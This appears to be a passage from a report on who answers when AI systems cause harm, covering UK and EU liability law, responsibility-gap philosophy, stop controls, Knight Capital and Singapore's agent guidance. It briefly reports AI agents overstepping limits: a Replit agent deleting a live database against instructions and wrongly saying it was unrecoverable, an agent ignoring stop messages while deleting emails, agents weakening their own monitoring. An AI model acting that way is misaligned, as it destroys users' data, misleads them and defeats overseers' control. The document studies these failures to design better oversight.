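The UK has gone further than the EU in one respect. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car, called the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. For example, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light.

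The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal that the user-in-charge must take over within a set period. Once that period ends, the user-in-charge is again responsible for the driving, like any other driver. Some duties, such as having insurance, remain even while the protection applies. Germany's technical supervisor also has a duty to act once signalled, but the British Act protects a person who may be reading a newspaper when the signal comes.

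The Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible in place of the driver. This is typically the car's manufacturer or the developer of its driving software. The company must have good repute, adequate finances and the ability to keep the car meeting the legal standard for self-driving for as long as the authorisation lasts. Regulators can fine it, order it to compensate people or suspend the authorisation. It commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information it had to provide, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can also be guilty.

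Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, people injured in a crash that a self-driving car caused don't have to wait for a ruling on who was at fault. The insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from the party at fault, which may be the manufacturer.

The British scheme would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez. It covers cars that the government has authorised as safe enough to drive without human monitoring, and Uber's test car needed constant monitoring. That restriction makes the scheme fair, since a company can't sell a car that still needs watching and then tell its owner to relax. It also makes the scheme hard to copy, because a regulator can test a car against careful human drivers, but there is no comparable test for a general-purpose agent whose tasks may range from booking flights to moving money. Even for cars, the scheme has little record so far, and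 in 2025 the government expected to have the full Act working only in the second half of 2027.

### Misuse and deterrence

The most common objection is that developers can't control what customers do. A hospital might use a program designed for adults' scans on children, or ignore the developer's warning that a doctor should check every result. It seems unfair to hold the developer responsible for the resulting harm, just as it would be unfair to blame the maker of a kitchen knife for a stabbing.

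The law already allows for this to some extent. Under the EU directive, a developer is responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, so it can defend itself if a customer used the product in a bizarre way. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated in law as its manufacturer. The developer's defence is harder to make when the misuse was foreseeable. If it knows that busy doctors skip the check, a warning in the manual is a weak precaution, and the program could instead require the doctor to record a finding before it shows its own. In 2025, an American jury similarly held Tesla partly liable for a crash even though the driver had been inattentive.

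Developers can also use contracts to make customers bear the cost of misuse. In the UK, contracts will probably remain the main way of dividing risk along AI supply chains, according to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*. Under the EU directive, though, a contract can't take away an injured person's claim against the developer.

The objection is much harder to answer for downloadable models. A stranger may retrain the weights to remove every safeguard without the developer knowing. If developers had to pay for all the resulting harm, hardly any would release weights, and researchers and small clinics would lose models they can inspect and run cheaply. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in it. This seems a sensible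 compromise for volunteers, but it's less satisfying for a model that could help someone attack a hospital network, because the attacker may be impossible to find and the developer will owe nothing.

The other objection is that liability keeps useful products off the market. This happened in the early 1980s, when American parents sued over injuries they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, several manufacturers stopped making it, and doctors faced shortages. An AI developer might similarly decide that a diagnostic program for a rare disease would earn too little to justify the risk of a lawsuit, and patients would lose a tool that does more good than harm.

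Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on each vaccine dose. Injured children could receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and manufacturers could predict their costs. A similar fund for AI would require agreement on which injuries count, and that is easier to reach for a vaccine than for software with thousands of uses.

Slabe would vary the rule with its purpose. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals, which is so dangerous that the keeper must pay for any harm, however careful they were. Slabe is sympathetic to this rule for compensation, but thinks that convicting a careful company would discourage valuable work and weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Allowing companies to defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable precautions avoids these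 problems, provided that they can tell in advance what a court will accept. Large developers can employ lawyers to find out, but a five-person start-up may leave the market or sell itself to a company that can afford them.

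## The view that no single person can fairly answer

Suppose the company behind the patient-ranking software tested it thoroughly, the hospital staffed the ward properly and the nurse did everything a careful nurse could do. The software still ranks a patient with sepsis last, because of a pattern nobody knew it had learned, and the patient is harmed. Defenders of the fourth view think it would be unfair to blame the company, the hospital or the nurse. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Many defenders still want someone to compensate the patient, and some want someone to explain what happened.

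### Machines that learn and weapons that choose

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary objects, where responsibility falls on whoever controlled the thing that went wrong. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argues that machines that learn break this rule. One example is a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, then injures a small child while galloping around the apartment. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. A programmer who writes every line of code can find and correct a mistake, but someone who trains a neural network can only test its behaviour from outside. Some errors are also unavoidable if the machine learns by trial and error while in use.

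Unlike the robot pet, many current AI models have weights that their developers fix before release, so a developer can test the same version that customers will use. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because no set of tests covers everything a general-purpose agent might do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

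- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict its choices, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the aircraft's choices are its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them.
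- **The aircraft.** Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and Sparrow doubts that machines will ever suffer in the way this requires.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. Human Rights Watch (2015) makes a similar argument about the law. It concludes that commanders would usually escape command responsibility, because the legal conditions are hard to meet when a weapon acts by itself.

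### Which premise fails when a human can stop the system

Put together, the two papers give roughly this argument:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Some AI systems act in ways that nobody who builds, deploys or operates them can foresee or control.
3. When such a system causes harm, it is therefore unfair to blame any of those people.
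4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. For some harms, then, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The second premise is weaker when a system has a working stop control, because unpredictable behaviour doesn't create a gap in responsibility if someone can recognise the harm as it begins and halt it. Someone walking a dog can't predict what it will chase but can hold on to the lead. Likewise, a supervisor who sees a warehouse robot pushing against a trapped colleague can press the stop button without knowing why the robot is doing it.

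Both philosophers anticipated this reply. Matthias thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has information the human lacks or handles too many variables too quickly. One example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check each result, nobody would need the software. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the radio link. Even a pilot who keeps the final decision may have to trust software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe.

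The second premise therefore holds where the harm is over before a supervisor could notice it, or where everything on the screen looks normal. It does not hold in the Tempe case, where an attentive driver would have had seconds to respond. It is also weaker for decisions made in advance, such as the instructions OpenAI gave the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, only one of which concerns blame. They add that systems without machine learning can also produce these gaps, for instance when many people each contribute a little to a harm. The last column of the table extends their scheme to systems with a supervisor.

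| Gap | What is missing | Example | Would a stop control help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Yes, if the supervisor could have used it in time |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Barely; the doctor can reject the diagnosis but still can't explain it |
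| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare agency whose contractor can't or won't say why its software failed | No |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A technology manager who sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not the manager's concern | No, and designers may take less care if they count on someone to step in |

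### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no single fix, such as more explainable software or a new liability rule, would close all four gaps. They favour "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it precisely by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. In their account, such control takes more than a human who is present or who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, and they set two conditions for it.

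The first is tracking, which requires the system, including the people who work with it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies. Its results were right, but researchers found that it was responding to snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, rather than to the animals. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

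The second is tracing, which requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one human who understands its abilities and limits and recognises his or her own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, if a pilot can't prevent a crash because the plane's collision-avoidance system leaves no way to intervene, responsibility may trace back to the pilot's failure to check the system before the flight. If no pilot could have discovered the problem, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

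The Uber car failed the tracking condition fairly clearly, because its software did not allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. Vasquez could brake, but it was doubtful that she could stay alert, and Uber's managers could have changed the arrangement but didn't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to treating the driver as the only person in control. Uber wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. Both aims shaped how the car behaved, so both parties owe the victim's relatives an explanation and share some of the blame.

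On this account, a stop button isn't enough for control and isn't always necessary. A driverless shuttle on its own lane with readable signs might meet both conditions with nobody watching it. The account is most useful to designers, who can check a system against the conditions before releasing it. It is less useful to a court after a system that failed the conditions has hurt someone. It also doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track, and by its own terms a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals.

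### Philosophers who deny the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine, while Matthias treats it as a fixed set of conditions that people either meet or don't.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues against the first premise in more detail. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Patchy sunlight delays the car's sensors. The car then signals Jacinta to take over, but too late for her to do so, and it injures the child. Porter accepts that nobody foresaw or controlled this, but argues that the people who delegated the driving are still responsible for the harm, including Jacinta, who used the car, and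 those who designed and approved it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they were negligent, whether they considered moral values as well as the size of the risk, and whether the car's purpose justified exposing other people to that risk.

This is persuasive about the designers and regulators, who had time to think about such risks. It seems harsh on Jacinta, who bought an approved product and used it as intended.

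Other critics accept some gaps. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility but not in culpability. Another reply is that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that bridge engineering has settled standards of care, while it is still unclear what proper care means for AI. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. If two patients need the last ventilator, any choice is terrible, and a machine could spare a doctor the burden of making it. But someone would still have to choose the machine's rule, so the burden might only move to a committee.

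### Taking responsibility without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. The argument uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver. Yet it would be appalling if he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener infers that he is "strictly answerable", and that this applies to anyone who

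- caused a harm, and
- had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if he or she fulfilled it.

The child's parents can demand that the driver acknowledge his part, explain what he did and assure them that he took care. His answer may be short and may include an apology. Unlike strict liability, strict answerability requires only an answer, not compensation or punishment.

If software had been driving the lorry, many people might meet both conditions, including the engineers, the testers, the officials who checked the software against the standards, and its user. A supervisor who could not have prevented the crash is a doubtful case, because it is hard to say that he or she caused it. In practice, a grieving family could receive short statements from forty people, each truthfully saying they had been careful, and someone would have to combine these into one account.

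One possible solution is for someone to volunteer to answer for the harm. Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility may be a "normative power", like giving consent, which lets people change what they owe others by saying the right words. A hospital director could tell the patient's family, "I will answer for this," and would then owe them a full explanation. Some philosophers go further and propose that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. That is harder to defend, because a person who did nothing wrong doesn't become blameworthy by volunteering. An organisation could also abuse either arrangement by pressing a junior supervisor to volunteer.

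### Paying the victim

Victims still have medical bills when nobody was at fault, but a negligence claim then fails. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*), which would have made fault easier to prove. Defenders of this view therefore look for ways to pay victims that don't depend on finding someone at fault. Matthias had already mentioned insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

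**Compulsory insurance** requires a company to buy cover before it uses a dangerous system, and the victim claims from the insurer. Ordinary liability insurance doesn't close the gap by itself, because it pays only if the policyholder is liable. Liability insurance works for Germany's driverless vehicles because the keeper is liable regardless of fault. An insurer can also charge more for a riskier system, which gives the company a reason to improve it. Setting such prices is difficult for new kinds of AI agent, because insurers have few past claims to base them on.

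**A no-fault fund** pays victims directly. New Zealand has had one since 1974, now run by the Accident Compensation Corporation. If a robot crushed a warehouse worker's hand there, the worker would file a claim, usually through a doctor. The corporation would help pay for treatment and, after the first week off work, normally pay 80 percent of lost earnings up to a limit. The worker wouldn't have to prove that the supervisor, the employer or the robot's developer did anything wrong. The money comes from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners, and from general taxes. In return, people generally can't sue for compensation for injuries the scheme covers. The scheme is for personal injury, so it wouldn't help someone whose savings an AI agent had given away.

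**Limited legal personhood** would let victims bring claims against the AI system itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can assign separately. An AI agent could be subject to penalties without having a vote or anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. Its example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent harmed someone, a court could seize its money or halt its software.

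Legal personhood for an agent could compensate a victim only if the agent had money. Unlike a ship, which is valuable and sits in a harbour, an agent might have no money and have copies in several countries. Companies might also create poorly funded agents to bear liability in their place, so legislators would probably have to require minimum capital or insurance. And an agent with a human supervisor usually has an owner or employer whom the victim can sue. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, is open to extending responsibility to agents where tracing becomes impractical, but still holds the owner ultimately responsible. Personhood therefore seems most useful for agents that nobody owns or supervises, which are not this report's main concern.

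### Compensation without anyone to explain

Critics object that these remedies compensate victims but leave nobody to explain the harm or prevent the next one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people have less reason to be careful if they can regularly escape blame. Compensation schemes also do nothing about risky behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Victims may also want an explanation of why they were hurt, which compensation doesn't provide.

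Defenders can reply that compensating victims, explaining what went wrong and preventing further harm are separate jobs that different institutions can do. New Zealand's injury scheme compensates patients, while a Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints about their care. The safety regulator can still prosecute an employer after the scheme has compensated an injured worker. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash explained far more than Vasquez's guilty plea did. People may also speak more openly to an investigator when their answers won't decide who pays.

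The reply works only if the investigators exist and can obtain the evidence. New Zealand's commissioner deals with providers of health and disability services, so a foreign software company whose program misled a doctor may be outside the commissioner's authority. If a country set up a fund for AI injuries but gave no one the power to demand the developer's records, it would bring about the outcome the critics fear.

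## Whether a stop control halts the harm in time

An investigator who obtains the developer's records can work out how much harm the stop control would have prevented. In the Tempe crash, the control might have prevented all the harm, because a driver watching the road could have stopped the car before it hit Herzberg. Other systems cause harm so fast, or take so long to stop, that even a quick and careful supervisor would prevent very little of it.

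### What a delay costs

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and after a faulty update the agent starts paying the wrong accounts. It makes 20 wrong payments a minute, each for $500. The supervisor takes 4 minutes to detect the problem and 2 minutes to decide to halt the agent, and the halt takes half a minute.

loss = payments per minute × amount × (detection + decision + halt)

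20 × $500 × (4 + 2 + 0.5) = $65,000

Detection accounts for $40,000 of the $65,000 loss, the decision for $20,000 and the halt for $5,000. A faster stop button could therefore save at most $5,000. The company would have lost $45,000 even if the supervisor had decided instantly, so it would be unfair to hold a hesitant supervisor responsible for the whole loss. Responsibility for the 4 minutes of detection depends on what the company provided. The delay is largely the supervisor's fault if they ignored an alarm that sounded after ten seconds, but largely the company's if they had to spot the pattern in a long list of payments.

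An automatic limit works even if no one notices the problem. If the payment software stops the agent after 10 payments and waits for approval, the agent reaches the limit in 30 seconds and the loss is $5,000. But correct payments count towards the limit too. A company that normally makes 20 payments a minute would not tolerate a halt every 30 seconds, and its staff would soon approve each request without checking. The limit has to count something rare in normal work, such as payments to accounts the company has never paid before.

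The company could also hold each payment for ten minutes before sending it. When the agent halts after six and a half minutes, all 130 wrong payments are still waiting and the company can cancel them. The delay hardly matters for an invoice due next week, but this method wouldn't work for a system that has to act at once.

These figures also give a rough test of whether the company was careless. The limit saves $60,000 each time such a fault occurs, so if the company could expect one fault every ten years, the limit is worth up to $6,000 a year. Under the Learned Hand formula, a company that could have adopted the limit for less than that but didn't would look negligent.

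### Ways to intervene

A pause is the mildest intervention. The agent stops taking new actions but keeps its work so it can resume later. This suits a supervisor who is unsure, because a mistaken pause of the payment agent only makes a few suppliers wait. A pause is a poor choice when waiting does harm, as with software that controls a patient's ventilator. It works only if the agent's software carries out the command.

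A supervisor can cancel an agent's passwords and keys even if the agent ignores a stop command, and the bank will then refuse its requests. The supervisor can do this quickly only if the company knows which keys the agent holds. Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and manage them all from one central system. If the agent has been using an employee's login, the supervisor has to lock out the employee too. Payments the bank has already accepted may still go through.

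Physical machines usually need to stop in a safe state. A driverless bus that stops immediately may end up on a level crossing, so its developer has to decide in advance where it should go and what it should do there. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state but sets no time limit for reaching it.

Some actions don't need to be stopped in time because someone can reverse them afterwards. Dayos, an automation company whose work IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security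 changes. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the effects of a password reset can't always be undone. If a reset lets in an intruder, Dayos can change the password again, but the intruder may already have read what was in the account.

Knowing in advance what can be reversed also helps. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Someone who relied on the agent's account might have given up.

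For actions that cannot be reversed, the remaining option is a checkpoint, where the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A slow supervisor then delays the action instead of letting the harm happen. But a person checking every payment in the example above would have three seconds for each, so checkpoints work best for actions that are both serious and fairly rare.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

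Many people imagine the ultimate stop control as a plug that someone can pull. Engineers are more careful about this. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors and other moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to a controlled stop, and then removes it.
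- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

A large circular saw shows the difference between category 0 and category 1 stops. If the saw's motor also acts as its brake, a category 0 stop cuts the power and leaves the blade spinning freely, so it may take longer to stop than it would with the power on. A category 1 stop brakes the blade before cutting the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, which suits a robot arm that needs power to hold a heavy crate in the air, but someone standing under the crate then depends on the arm staying still. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

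*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a law on machinery that applies from 20 January 2027, makes similar distinctions but gives no numbers. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its moving parts or, if it needs to keep the energy on, monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger a protective movement, such as reversing a pair of rollers to free a trapped hand. Manufacturers must also design for power cuts, so that a machine doesn't drop what it is holding. They may keep some circuits live after a shutdown to hold parts in place or protect information.

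The same law treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute, so a manufacturer can't leave a dangerous blade uncovered and rely on an alert employee to press a stop button. This weakens the case for blaming the employee first, because the employee should be the last of several protections.

Stopping software partway through a task can also cause harm. A program stopped halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. A trading program that stops suddenly may leave its owner holding shares that the program was about to sell. The supervisor needs to know what a stop will leave unfinished, and only the system's designers can tell them in advance.

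### Remote supervisors of mobile machines

The EU's machinery law also covers machines that move around by themselves, such as robots that carry goods through a warehouse, but it excludes most road vehicles. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for overseeing such a machine. The supervisor watches remotely and only some of the time, through a device that relays information and alerts and can send a few commands.

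The supervisor can use this device only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of where it is and what it is doing. It must also alert the supervisor when a dangerous or unforeseen situation, present or impending, requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

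The machine must do much more than the supervisor. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving it orders. Depending on the risks, the machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. So if a supervisor orders a robot to start while a colleague is standing in front of it, the robot should not hit the colleague. If it did, suspicion would fall first on the manufacturer, although the supervisor might still have to explain the order.

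One odd provision requires the supervisor's device to accept commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. This restriction makes sense for starting a machine remotely, but read literally, it also covers stopping one. A supervisor whose camera had failed could then not halt a robot that might be about to hit someone. The robot's own sensors would have to trigger the stop, and the supervisor would have a strong excuse for not having done so.

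The European Union also requires machines whose behaviour changes as they learn to allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. These records would help an investigator find out whether and when the machine sent an alert. But they are kept only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the legal requirements, so an injured worker can't use this rule to obtain them.

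### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have longer experience with software that does harm faster than people can react. The best-known case is Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

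In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still contained a defective function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated this function, and the server kept buying and selling to fill 212 customer orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with about $3.5 billion in purchases and about $3.15 billion in short sales that it didn't want. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute the system ran.

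Knight could have found the fault before losing any money. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Most of the later delay came after staff had noticed the problem. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring program showed positions but not the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure to halt the faulty system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated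 the old function on those servers too.

The account collecting Knight's unwanted shares had a $2 million ceiling, but Knight had not connected the ceiling to anything that could stop new orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at that limit would have acted almost at once, faster than even an alert person watching the same figures could have.

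The SEC's action against Knight focused on the company's failure to have a second technician check the work, rather than on the technician who missed a server. The SEC thought a second check could have averted the whole event. Knight accepted a censure and agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The company seems the right target. Disconnecting the system in the first minute would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but Knight had given no employee clear instructions to do that.

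### Europe's kill functionality

EU law now requires trading firms to have the kind of stop that Knight lacked. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

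The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises EU financial markets, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a trading firm does not need a single kill switch. A combination of switches and procedures is enough, as long as one decision can withdraw all the orders at once. The procedures may work gradually to avoid disturbing the market. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

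Kill functionality has limited power because it cancels only unfilled orders. At Knight, exchanges filled millions of orders, and cancelling the rest would have left the firm with everything it had already bought. The automatic controls probably matter more. Firms must cap the size and value of orders and limit how often a strategy can repeat. The repetition limit works like the 10-payment limit. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

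The regulation requires more of people than the machinery law does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. They must then respond in a timely manner and take remedial action where necessary, which is closer to a personal duty than anything the EU AI Act puts on overseers. Firms must also train these employees and test their communication channels, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A trader who had the alert, the training and the authority, and still did nothing, would find it hard to justify that failure.

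A trading firm remains fully responsible even if it buys its software from someone else. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA (2026) adds that a firm should be able to suspend or end its algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or help. A hospital or warehouse that rents an AI agent could reasonably ask for the same ability.

Exchanges provide a second stop that doesn't depend on the firm's own computers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself. This is valuable because the fault that sends out bad orders may also prevent the firm from withdrawing them. Few users of AI agents have anything like it, although a bank that can block all payments from a customer's account comes close.

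### Singapore's checkpoints and deny-by-default rule

In its framework for AI agents, IMDA recommends that an agent stop at a checkpoint in four situations:

- before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about a patient
- before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- when it does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
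- when its user has asked for a checkpoint, for example on purchases above a certain price

The person who approves an action needs a short, clear request that explains the risk, not pages of raw data. For the riskiest actions, the organisation can require that person to write down a reason. This slows the work, but it gives an investigator more evidence than a record of a click.

Organisations should also set agents to refuse an action by default if the approval process fails, whether because the supervisor is unreachable or because nobody has set a rule for a new kind of action. The EU's machinery law similarly prohibits a robot from operating without an active supervisory function. Doing nothing is safe for a warehouse robot and for most payments, but if an agent that orders blood for a hospital refuses an order at 3 a.m., it could leave a surgeon without supplies. The hospital would need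 a second person on call, and it should answer for the shortage if it didn't arrange one.

IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions, because an agent might not follow them. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The ceiling doesn't ensure that each employee gets the right salary, but it limits the possible loss and shows who set that limit.

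An incident in February 2026 shows how approval can fail when it depends on an instruction. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had begun deleting emails from Yue's inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns an AI model into a personal assistant. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which it did on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and Yue thought the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long conversation to save space. Yue messaged the agent from a phone to stop, but it kept deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the program.

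Unlike Knight's staff, who had seen the problem but spent 45 minutes without deciding to disconnect, Yue understood the problem and decided at once, and lost time only because the halt didn't work from a phone. A mail account that required separate approval for deletions would have helped, while more vigilance would not. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is to enforce approval through the system where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction. Yue was the deployer, the supervisor and the victim, so nobody had to decide who should answer. If an employee had been watching the same agent in a company's inbox, the company would have had to explain why its only safeguard was an instruction given in a chat.

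### Faults that make a stop control useless

These cases and rules suggest several ways a supervisor's stop control can fail to stop the harm. A drill in which staff halt the system under realistic conditions can reveal each of them before an accident.

| Fault | Drill that reveals it | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No safe state | Halt a test copy in the middle of a difficult task and see what it leaves behind | The developer, or the deployer if it ignored a warning about where the system could safely halt |
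| No authority | Ask the most junior person on the night shift to halt the system without phoning anyone | The deployer |
| The control depends on the system it should halt | Make a test copy freeze or ignore commands, then try to halt it | Whoever designed the control, usually the developer |
| The halt reaches only part of the system | Check whether linked machines, copies or other agents are still running | Whoever connected them, usually the deployer |
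| Nobody has tested the control | Run the first drill | The deployer, or the supervisor if testing was part of the job |

A lack of authority to stop the system is easy to underestimate because it doesn't show on any diagram of the system. If the payment agent's supervisor has a working stop button but must wait ten minutes for a manager to call back and authorize its use, the company loses another $100,000. A company that punishes employees for false alarms creates a milder version of the same problem.

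Several parties may have to answer when their faults combine. Suppose a developer sells a warehouse robot whose stop button sends its signal through the same computer that steers the robot. The computer freezes, and the robot crushes a worker's foot while the supervisor repeatedly presses the button. The developer should answer first, because it chose a design in which one failure disables both the steering and the stop. But a drill that simulated a frozen computer would have exposed the problem, so the warehouse operator should explain why it never ran one.

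Some AI agents have weakened their own monitoring, so an agent should not have permission to change its alarms or its stop control. The company can test these restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions, as IMDA suggests.

A test of a stop control is useful only if it resembles the emergency the control is meant for. Knight's monitoring program fell behind when trading became heavy, and a test during light trading might not have shown this. The European Commission requires trading firms to test their systems and emergency controls every year with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months, and to test their plans for shutting down algorithms every year. ESMA advises firms to consider another test whenever they change how the kill switch works. A yearly test may be too infrequent for an AI agent whose tools and permissions change every week.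 Gardhouse and colleagues similarly think regulators can't intervene effectively in agents' actions if they check on the agents only occasionally.

The company should measure the time from the system's first wrong action to its last, not just until someone presses the stop button. It should also record separately how long detection, the decision to stop and the halt took, because a better alarm can speed up the first, clearer authority the second and a faster control the third.

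Drill results can later help decide who should answer. If staff take six and a half minutes to stop the payment agent in a drill and the company keeps running it without a limit, the company knows that one fault could cost $65,000 even if staff respond as quickly as they did in the drill. It can't then fairly blame a supervisor who takes six and a half minutes during a real fault. If that supervisor had taken one minute in every drill but twenty during the real fault, the company would have good reason to ask what happened.

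## Whether a supervisor can notice the problem and decide in time

Staff in a drill usually know something is about to go wrong. On an ordinary shift, a supervisor has no such warning and may have to pick out one harmful action after hours of harmless ones. Recent experiments suggest that people are bad at this and get worse as the shift goes on.

### Approving what an agent does

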